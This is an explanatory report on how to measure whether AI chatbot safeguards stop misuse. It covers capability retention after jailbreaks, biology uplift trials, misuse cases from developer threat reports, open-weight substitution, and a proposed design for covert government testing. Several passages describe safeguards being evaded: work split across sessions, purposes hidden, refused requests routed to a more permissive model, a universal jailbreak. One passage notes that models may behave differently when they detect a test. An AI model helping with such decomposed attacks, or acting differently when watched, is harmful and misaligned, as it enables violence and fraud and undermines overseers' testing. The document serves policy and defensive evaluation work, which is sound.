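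A jailbroken model may also lack the knowledge that its answer seems to contain. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models' knowledge of harmful subjects separately from their resistance to jailbreaks and found that the two did not match. They also found that language models acting as graders tended to judge harmfulness by toxic wording. A model could therefore invent a sinister-sounding procedure, and a grader with no more expertise could count it as a successful jailbreak.

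This argument is much weaker for newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost an average of 7.7%, and only about 2% under the strongest attack in the study. On every set of questions, Opus 4.6 scored higher after a jailbreak than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

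Zhu and colleagues work for Anthropic, which would gain from the opposite result, since a large loss of ability would make a failed safeguard less serious. They advise developers not to count on such a loss when arguing that a model is safe. Their figures may somewhat overstate what an attacker would get. For each jailbreak, they reported the best result from ten ways of asking, but an attacker who doesn't know the right answers can't tell which way is best. Losses were also larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and averaged 40% in a preliminary test on a longer agentic task. A jailbroken model may therefore recall facts nearly as well as usual but manage a project noticeably worse.

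### What the uplift trials found

An accurate answer still adds nothing if the person could have managed without it. To measure how much AI helps, known as uplift, researchers give some people an AI system and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. Early trials found little difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, describes two of them. An OpenAI study of 100 people using GPT-4 found at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, AI made no significant difference to how viable attack plans were. Both used models that are now very old.

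The largest laboratory trial took place between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring how much they help an attacker who has got past the safeguards.

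Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out either a large reduction or more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, and they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

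Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated an average gain of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

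The inability of text to teach manual skill may be only part of the explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the hardest tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used the right materials with a suitable method, and 41% of those succeeded. Many of the others had failed before manual skill could make a difference, and the models had often given bad advice.

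Those 29 people may have been more capable than the rest, so 41% is probably too high an estimate for the whole group. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial with current models could find much more uplift. The trial's results appeared six months after the laboratory work ended, and such a delay is hard to avoid. In a reflection published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people behind the trial notes that such in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

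Novices already gained a lot from AI on computer-based tasks in 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems that took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets that had an expert comparison. The laboratory trial used models of largely the same generation, so the type of task probably explains much of the difference in results. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests people could gain more as they learn to use AI well.

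The study by Zhang and colleagues offers some evidence on safeguards, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could also serve a harmful purpose. However, this figure is self-reported, and the tasks were not actual attacks. The study also has other weaknesses. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, switching between having AI and not having it, and a few participants found some of the questions online.

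Amazon tested attack planning more directly. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used an unreleased model from the start, another used only a search engine, and a third planned without the model and then revised with its help. Experts marked the plans without knowing which had involved AI. To count as "material" uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the marking scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

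Only the radiological plans met that standard. For chemical attacks, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of cases, yet the model did not produce material uplift. A grader who saw only the answers, and not how well people did with a search engine, would presumably have called them dangerous. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and says the new version no longer crossed the threshold. Researchers could not test the plans by carrying them out, so the chance of success is an expert's estimate, as it is for the plans that GAO's experts judged viable.

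The three more recent trials tested only people with little or no expertise in the subject. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A small gain for novices is therefore weak evidence of how much the same model would help a capable graduate.

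### Known cases of misuse

Misuse of chatbots has already done real harm, and the clearest known cases are in computer crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used Claude to break into companies. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. AI agents did nearly all of the work in another theft, which reached the systems of more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours.

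In a case from Iran, an operator used free Claude accounts to build spyware and fake login pages aimed at people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were plainly malicious. Its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into small pieces across several sessions, and the operator still obtained a spyware toolkit. A benchmark of direct requests would have recorded a 90% refusal rate for the same behaviour.

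The weapons cases are harder to judge. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding the purpose and splitting the work across sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed, since the group asked Claude why within hours. In the formula's terms, the group got help, but its plan had not succeeded by that point. It had also built simulation tools that do not depend on Claude, so banning its accounts did not remove everything it had gained.

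Authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI chatbots to plan mass shootings, ABC News reports. These cases show that violent people ask chatbots for help, but not whether the answers made the attacks possible, made them easier or made no difference, because nobody can know how the attacks would have gone without the chatbots.

Anthropic's estimates of uplift have the same problem, since they rest on its investigators' judgement, without a comparison group. But the cases involve two kinds of gain that a laboratory trial of novices would miss. The weapons developers already had expertise and hardware, and used Claude in place of extra engineers. In the cyber cases, Anthropic says that individuals ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In computer crime, an AI agent can also carry out much of the attack itself, so there may be no manual step at which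 a badly prepared person fails.

### Why known cases cannot give a failure rate

A failure rate for safeguards would be the number of people who got harmful help divided by the number who tried to get it. Threat reports include neither number. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it found them through its own automated safeguards and investigations, so the data leave out anyone who escaped both. The September report is even more selective, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse".

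Suppose two companies each ban 100 accounts for serious misuse, but the first detects half of all such accounts and the second detects 1%. The first then had 200 of these accounts and the second had 10,000. Their public reports would show the same number of bans, although the second company had fifty times as many such accounts. If the second company improved its detection, it would ban more accounts and might look more dangerous, although its product had become safer.

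A list of known cases also leaves out people whom the safeguards stopped or deterred. Someone who asks once, gets a refusal and gives up probably never appears in a threat report, and someone who expects to be refused or reported may never ask. But an absence of known cases doesn't prove safety either. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which could mean that the safeguards worked or that its investigators missed the misuse.

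### Substitution by open-weight models

The uplift from a chatbot depends on what else is available. If an open-weight model with its refusals removed answers just as well, the chatbot gives almost no uplift to anyone able to use that model. Jailbreaking the chatbot then does little extra harm, so its resistance to jailbreaks also offers little protection.

Removing refusals from an open-weight model is often cheap, and people share the altered versions online. When someone runs one privately, no company can see the conversation or cut off access. A published refusal rate describes only the version the developer released. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, says that the company's first open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that figure would not apply to a copy retrained to comply.

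Anthropic's September report describes a case of substitution. The company blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that resold access to AI models to life scientists. The platform's developer built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists meant harm, but a malicious customer could have used the same service.

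A model that does not refuse must still be capable enough to help someone cause harm. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that when the developers of an open-weight model family tested versions with the refusals removed, these gave realistic-looking instructions for some kinds of weapon. None of the instructions they examined was enough to make a weapon at home, and none added anything to what is on the web. These models are medium-sized, and the test left out biological and nuclear weapons, so the result does not extend to the strongest open-weight models. Most individuals lack the expensive hardware needed to run those, but a hosting service could run an altered copy and sell access.

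Even where a good substitute exists, some people will not find it, manage to set it up or bother to try. Suppose that 1,000 people seek harmful help from a chatbot and its safeguards stop 900 of them. If 540 of them then switch to an equally useful open-weight model, the other 360 still get no help. The people who give up are more likely to be impulsive or unskilled than well organised, so safeguards on one product should do more to prevent a teenager's attack than a state's weapons programme.

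Delay and weaker tools can hinder capable people too. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher outside the US spent weeks using Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judges that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that a more capable model would have helped substantially more. The company is assessing its own safeguards, but its judgment fits the evidence that weaker models know less. Anthropic found the work because the researcher stayed on a service it could monitor. If the safeguards had pushed the researcher to a private copy of an open-weight model, Anthropic could not have seen the work.

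## How would a covert testing programme for AI work?

In a covert testing programme, testers would use ordinary accounts to seek harmful help, without revealing the test to the model or its developer, and record how many of them got it and how long it took. GAO's four chatbot tests were too few to give a failure rate. About 76 tests of each product would be enough to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 20% one. Legal risk and the safe handling of dangerous answers are harder problems than the statistics. The European Commission may have had the power to run such tests since August 2026, but the law's wording leaves some doubt.

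### Choosing the attacks and the attackers

TSA's headquarters red team is a useful model because in 2016 it rebuilt its methods so that its findings would apply to airports nationwide. According to GAO's 2019 audit, the team follows current intelligence and uses only scenarios in which a real attack would kill people. It generally avoids testing weaknesses that TSA already understands well. An AI programme could draw on police cases and developers' threat reports. It should leave out tasks for which a search engine works just as well.

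The programme also has to decide whom the testers represent. It might use three profiles, such as these:

| Profile | Background | Time allowed | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive person | None | 1 hour | One free account |
| Patient novice | None | 24 working hours | One paid subscription |
| Trained attacker | A degree in a relevant subject | 80 working hours | Several competing products |

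A product might stop nearly all the impulsive people and few of the trained attackers, so the programme should report each profile separately. Each tester should fit the profile they represent, whereas GAO used professionals posing as novices. The programme could recruit real novices, as the uplift trials did, but it would then be paying members of the public to learn how to plan attacks. It would have to vet them carefully and give them less dangerous scenarios than the professionals get.

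### Keeping the test secret

Testers should get access the same way other customers do, on both free and paid plans and in more than one country, since SpaceXAI told GAO that it moderates some accounts differently. They may also need false names, which GAO has used before. HSToday's *GAO undercover investigation finds persistent fraud risks in health insurance subsidy program* describes a test in which GAO created 20 fictitious identities and used them to apply for health coverage. A university researcher who did the same might be committing fraud.

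TSA's team gives each tester a detailed cover story for the trip. It also bars testers from returning to an airport within a set period, because some used to visit the same airports so often that screeners might have recognised them. Chatbot testers would likewise need a plausible reason for asking and should write in their own words. Requests copied from a public benchmark might let the model detect the test, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

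TSA's team tests several checkpoints at an airport simultaneously and leaves after the first round, because word spreads among the screeners. An AI developer that noticed a test could tighten its filters for every user within hours, so the programme should also run its tests of a product close together. It should record the model version each day, because otherwise it could average results from different versions.

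To prevent accidents, a few people have to know about the test. TSA's team tells the airport's security director and the local police just before a test begins. Telling the police matters more in a chatbot test, because OpenAI refers some users to law enforcement, and officers who received a report of a bomb plot might raid a tester's home. The programme could give a police contact a sealed list of test accounts to check against any referrals.

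It is less clear whether anyone at the developer should know about the tests. An informed employee could stop the company from raising a public alarm, but what happened at San Francisco airport shows how easily insiders can compromise a test. If the programme needs a contact at the company, that person should work outside the safety and moderation teams and should not know which accounts belong to testers.

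### Fixing the rules beforehand

In a single test, one tester could pursue one scenario on one product until they had information that looked usable or reached the profile's time limit. The rules also have to cover suspended accounts. A patient attacker could often open another account, so the programme could reasonably allow the patient novice a second one and record that the tester needed it. Most importantly, the programme should decide this before anyone has seen the results.

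A programme would also need to write down in advance which results it will exclude. TSA's team does this, excluding, for example, a test of an officer who has already faced the same item. Without such a rule, a programme could change its findings by dropping results it has already seen. Suppose 8 of 40 testers succeed, a failure rate of 20% for the model. If the developer then persuades the programme to drop six of the successes because those testers were "unrealistically persistent", the rate falls to 2 of 34, or about 6%.

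### Judging the answers and measuring uplift

Experts would then judge whether each tester ended up with a usable plan. They should see everything the tester collected, including the harmless-looking answers, without knowing which product it came from. At least two experts should grade each plan independently, since graders often disagree about indirect help.

Some of the plans they mark should come from people who had no chatbot. The following invented results show why.

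| Group | Share with a usable plan after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 20% |
| Internet and the chatbot as sold | 50% |
| Internet and the same model without safeguards | 80% |

The chatbot as sold gives an uplift of 30 percentage points. Without safeguards it would give 60, so the safeguards prevent half of the possible uplift. The 50% success rate of the group using the chatbot as sold could not show this alone, because if half of the internet-only group had also succeeded, the chatbot would have added nothing.

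The third group is hard to include in a covert test because only the developer can supply a version of its model without safeguards. The programme could ask the developer for that version after the covert part ended, or use an altered open-weight model of similar ability.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose that testers make n independent tries against a product and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

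(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is poor for very small samples, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Tests, all without a success | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If all four chatbots had resisted GAO's tests, the result would have been very weak evidence of safety, because a 50% failure rate across such tests would still have been plausible.

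When some tests succeed, statisticians usually give a 95% confidence interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For the 67 misses in 70 airport tests, the exact interval is about 88% to 99%. For GAO's four successes in four tries, it is about 40% to 100%. The lower end is the success rate p at which four straight successes would have a 2.5% chance, so p⁴ = 0.025. The airport interval is much narrower, but neither interval allows for an unrepresentative choice of airports, chatbots or scenarios.

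Comparing two products takes more tests than showing that both can fail. The number needed for each product is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For failure rates of 5% and 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2075 / 0.0225, or about 72. A slightly more careful version gives 76. The table shows how quickly the number grows when the products are closer together.

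| Failure rates to tell apart | Tests needed per product |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 76 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

With a limit of 24 working hours per test, 76 tests of one product would take up to 1,824 hours, or about one person's working year. A government could afford that for several products. TSA's team ran 280 tests for a single scenario in fiscal year 2016. But no team of human testers is likely to run 2,300 day-long tests, so measuring small differences between well-protected products will require automated testing such as FAR.AI's.

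These numbers also assume that the tests are independent, which they would not be if a few people ran most of them. A skilled tester will tend to succeed repeatedly. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tests per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If ten testers run eight tests each and ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 2.4 and the 80 tests are worth only about 33 independent ones. Forty testers running two each would give the equivalent of about 67. For a comparison of products, it also helps if every tester tries every product in random order, because a skilled tester then raises the failure rates of all of them.

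### Recording the company's response and retesting

A covert test can also show whether the developer notices the misuse. For every test, the programme should record the time of each refusal, filtered answer, warning and suspension, and when the tester first had usable information. It should also leave the test accounts untouched for some weeks afterwards, because a late suspension might still prevent an attack that takes a month to prepare. But waiting leaves a serious weakness open to other users. A short limit on the wait, with an exception for the worst findings, would be a reasonable compromise.

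Once the developer learns of the test, its staff can match the testers' records with the company's logs. TSA's testers similarly meet the screeners and their supervisors after a test and record which task failed and why. In a chatbot test, the cause of a failure might be the model's training, a filter that missed the request, a reviewer who saw the warning too late or a policy that allowed the answer.

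Zenko argues that tests should be independent and unannounced, and that an institution needs a plan for correcting the problems found. He criticises TSA headquarters for neither requiring local directors to act on test recommendations nor tracking whether they did. An AI programme could avoid this by setting a deadline for each finding and naming a person responsible for acting on it.

The retest should include new conversations as well as the original ones, because a developer may have blocked only the wording that worked the first time. Testers who haven't seen the original conversations should write the new ones. To confirm that a fix has cut the failure rate from 20% to 5%, the programme would need about 76 tests before the fix and 76 after.

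### What cooperative testing finds

Most government testing of leading AI models is cooperative, meaning the developer knows about it and helps. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one example in unusual detail. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a team of government scientists, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites for its user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with an attack on the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

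AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI repeatedly strengthened the safeguards for AISI to attack again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product's software, and others led it to retrain classifiers or enforce the rules better.

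Anthropic has also worked with both institutes. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the government teams found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* reports that Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft have since joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving US government scientists access to unreleased models.

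An undercover tester with a subscription would probably have missed many of these weaknesses, and could not have found them before release. OpenAI says that AISI's access exposed failures that malicious users would find much harder to encounter. This access also makes repairs much faster, because testers can often tell the developer which component failed.

But some of the same conditions make cooperative testing a poor measure of what happens to an ordinary attacker. OpenAI switched off account bans for AISI so that its testers could keep working. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably catch a real attacker and lead to a ban. That is a reasonable inference, but AISI could not check it with the bans off. A covert test could check whether a ban follows and how quickly. In GAO's test,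 one company suspended the account only after the investigators had finished.

Cooperative testing is better for finding and repairing weaknesses, and covert testing is better for checking whether the finished product and the company's staff stop people from misusing it. Running the same scenarios both ways would also help show whether the developer's own results are reliable. TSA compares its local and visiting teams this way, and treats a large gap in their detection rates as a sign that the local results are unreliable. If a developer's own testers failed to get harmful help in 95% of tests and covert testers failed in only 70%, outsiders would have a good reason to distrust the developer's other figures.

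### Covert tests of banks

EU law already requires covert testing of some financial firms. The European Central Bank published a common method, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires firms selected by the authorities to undergo a similar test, normally at least every three years.

Specialists first study which criminals or states might attack the firm and how. Testers then spend at least 12 weeks imitating those attackers against the firm's live systems. A small "control team" inside the firm knows about the test and can stop it if something goes wrong, but the staff who defend the systems do not know about it. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the next system, so that the test also covers the later defences. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the attack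 together.

An AI programme could copy most of this. Giving testers a leg-up would be particularly useful, because if the model refuses everything in the first hour, the later safeguards go untested. The programme should score those tests separately, since a real attacker would not have had the help.

However, the bank tests provide little evidence about how often covert testers succeed. Authorities confirm that a firm has completed its test but keep the detailed findings confidential, so there is no public equivalent of the 67 misses in 70 airport tests. Confidentiality probably makes banks more willing to cooperate, and it keeps the findings from criminals, but it also prevents customers from comparing banks.

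### Covert orders to DNA companies

A covert test of companies that make synthetic DNA has produced a public result. Many of these companies check their customers and compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders to see whether the checks worked. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that the researchers received all the genetic material needed to recreate the 1918 pandemic influenza virus and the toxin ricin. DC Journal reports that 36 of 38 companies shipped material related to the virus, and that the FBI oversaw the experiment.

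Thirteen of the 38 companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders, and 12 of those 13 shipped the order. Membership was visible compliance, but in this test it was almost no guide to whether a company would stop the order. Esvelt, who heads the MIT laboratory, makes the same point about companies that check for hazardous sequences in his article *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*.

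The test also exposed a weakness that no company could have found by testing itself, because none could see what the others had shipped. A covert AI programme might find something similar if its testers could use several chatbots for one task, as the trained attacker in the table above can. The DNA result has limits too. Making a virus takes much more than receiving the material, and the FBI's involvement gave the researchers protection that a criminal would lack.

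Later work has tried to make such tests routine. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, a project plan from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, describes a team that would invent customers and sequences and place orders through companies' normal systems. The companies and law enforcement agencies would help design the framework. Their help should make the findings more useful and the test safer, but companies that know roughly what to expect may be more alert than usual.

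Covert test results are also used to argue for regulation. In *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cites several red-team studies in concluding that two decades of voluntary measures have not made screening effective enough.

### Terms of service, account bans and criminal law

AI companies' terms generally forbid users from seeking help with violence or bypassing safeguards. The company could ban or sue a tester who does either. A ban is a useful result in a covert test, but researchers may hesitate to run such tests if they could lose accounts they need for other work.

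In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to protect people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would promise not to sue them for the research (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Universities or other trusted bodies could vet the researchers to keep criminals from claiming the same protection.

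The technical safe harbour is poorly suited to covert testing. If a company has to know which accounts to exempt from bans, it knows who the testers are, and the test can no longer show how quickly it would have banned them. It would be better to apply the protection after the test. The tester would register a plan with an independent body beforehand, and once that body confirmed that the tester had followed it, the company would restore the accounts and drop any legal claim against the tester.

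No company can promise immunity from criminal law. In the United States, researchers worry mainly about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under it for good-faith security research, but the department can withdraw that policy, and the policy doesn't stop private lawsuits. The policy also concerns security flaws in computers and software, and it is uncertain whether a chatbot that gives dangerous advice has that kind of flaw.

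Possessing the answers can also be illegal. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Research may count as one, but a tester who relied on it would risk prosecution. The law is clearer on sexual images of children, since creating one is a crime even if the aim is to show that a model can do it. In November 2025 the British government proposed a narrow exception that would let authorised testers check whether models can produce such images. An exception for named testers and a defined purpose would suit a covert programme better than a general right to break the rules.

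### Handling the answers and publishing the results

A programme large enough to give good statistics could produce dozens of usable attack plans. If 20% of 76 tests succeeded, the programme would have about 15 plans for one product and one scenario. Anyone who stole the files would have more plans than most attackers could get from the chatbot.

The programme can reduce this danger by ending each test as soon as the experts have enough to judge, and by choosing scenarios in which one critical step can stand for the whole plan. It should keep the records on offline computers, limit access to them and delete the most dangerous parts after the retest. The chatbot company will still have a copy of every conversation, so the programme should ask it to restrict access too.

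Publishing the details of a working jailbreak would help attackers immediately, while publishing the number of tests, attacker profiles, time limits and failure rates would help them much less. Whether to name the products is a harder decision. GAO's choice not to match platforms to plans keeps attackers from learning which product was easiest to exploit, but it also stops buyers from avoiding that product and reduces the pressure on its developer.

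Software researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. A covert programme could do the same, then publish each product's name, failure rate, uncertainty range and retest result. Open-weight models need a different rule, because people will keep using the old copies. For these models, the programme might publish the failure rate but never the method.

Too much secrecy can also defeat the purpose of testing, as it did when DHS kept a finding about airport checkpoints from TSA's own leaders. At a minimum, the people who must fix a weakness need the full details, and someone independent of both the programme and the developer should be able to check the grading.

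### Who has the power to test without notice

Anyone can open a chatbot account, so a government body can run a basic covert test without special access. GAO has tested chatbots, which FedScoop reports departed somewhat from its usual reviews of government. GAO can report to Congress but cannot order a company to change its product. CAISI and AISI have tested OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, which a company could presumably leave.

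The European Commission has stronger powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. It has two routes, and only one appears to allow secrecy. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots. It can do this to investigate serious risks across the EU, or to check a developer's compliance when other information is insufficient. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, but the demand must state its purpose and reasons, so the developer knows that an evaluation is coming.

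The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detailed rules for these evaluations. Access can extend to the model's parameters and to anything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The developer would know about the evaluation but not see its contents, which would keep the test items private. However, safeguards that review a user's history may depend on the same logs, so an evaluation without logging could fail to show how well those safeguards work.

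The other route comes from a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The EU AI Act's *Article 75a* gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether products on sale follow the rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the new powers to 2 August 2026. One of them, from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), lets authorities acquire product samples "including under a cover identity" and examine them for evidence of non-compliance. The AI Office must notify a company when it opens a formal investigation, but it can use these powers before then, so officials could plausibly pose as customers before identifying themselves.

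The EU AI Act's introductory text explains that this route covers AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok appear to fit. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, from the digital policy project CADE, adds that the AI Office also has authority over AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and some high-risk uses. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as a shop's chatbot that runs on another company's model, and they have the same power to buy samples under a false identity.

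It is unclear whether the power covers long covert tests of chatbots. The 2019 regulation deals with products in general, and an official who buys a toy under a false name has plainly acquired a sample. But a chatbot subscription is a continuing service, and the wording doesn't settle whether weeks of conversation under a false identity count as examining a sample. The authorities must also use their powers proportionately, which might rule out a long deception when a request for information would be enough.

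A larger doubt is whether a covert test could reveal a breach. Officials can take samples under a cover identity to find breaches of the rules, but the AI Act sets no limit on how often a system may comply with harmful requests. Its main duties to assess and reduce serious misuse risks apply to the developers of the most capable models. The AI Office checks compliance with those duties through the announced route, while the covert route applies to the finished product. If a covert test obtained harmful help from a chatbot, the company could argue that this was not a breach, and the Commission could reply that the developer had failed to control the underlying model's risks. Until the Commission explains its position or a court decides, a covert test might be more useful for deciding which models to evaluate openly than for supporting a fine.

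## How do commercial incentives shape which safety figures are published?

AI developers choose most of the safety figures they publish, and they have commercial reasons to prefer refusal rates to tests of misuse resistance. Researchers have documented large gaps in what companies report, and cases where a "safety" score mostly measured something else. There is much less evidence that developers hide bad results, partly because outsiders cannot see unpublished tests.

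### Why a refusal rate is easier to publish

Running HarmBench's 510 requests on a new model takes an afternoon and probably costs less than $100 in model usage. It produces a single percentage that buyers can compare with a rival's and that will usually look good for a leading model. Trajectory Labs, by contrast, spent 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 on a single kind of task. Results like that take a paragraph to explain and are hard to compare. If the testers succeed, publishing the result embarrasses the developer and shows attackers that the product is worth their effort.

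Over-refusal adds a second pressure. A customer who asks a harmless question and gets a refusal may switch to a competitor, so the developer loses business immediately from false alarms. When a safeguard is too weak, most of the harm falls on people other than the developer.

There is some evidence that customers avoid safeguards that get in their way. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. About 62% of users had turned the prompts off at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. A developer with these numbers would have reason to make its safeguards less intrusive, although a permission prompt is different from a refusal.

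Companies use refusal figures to promote their models, as OpenAI did with Astra. It is reasonable to infer that they also choose their tests with the likely results in mind.

Selective publication could mislead readers even if every published number were accurate. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 10% of attempts, and its developer runs 20 tests of 50 attempts each. The measured failure rates will range from about 2% to 18% by chance alone. If the developer publishes only the five lowest rates, the published figures will average a little under 5%, about half the true rate. A reader who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran cannot correct for this.

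### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

A company can also publish a safety figure that would have improved anyway as its models became more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) defined the term as presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety, and checked which safety benchmarks made this possible.

They first gave each of 26 open-weight chat models an ability score. They collected the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put the results on a common scale, and found the weighted sum that best separated the models. The score captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. They then calculated the rank correlation between the ability score and each safety benchmark, after arranging every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

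| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Understanding sentences chosen because they fooled older models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions about safety | 0.72 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Withholding harmful help | −0.18 |
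| HarmBench, three kinds of jailbreak | Withholding harmful help under attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ANLI, a test of robustness, was no more distinct from general ability than they were from each other. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model, then announce the result as progress on safety.

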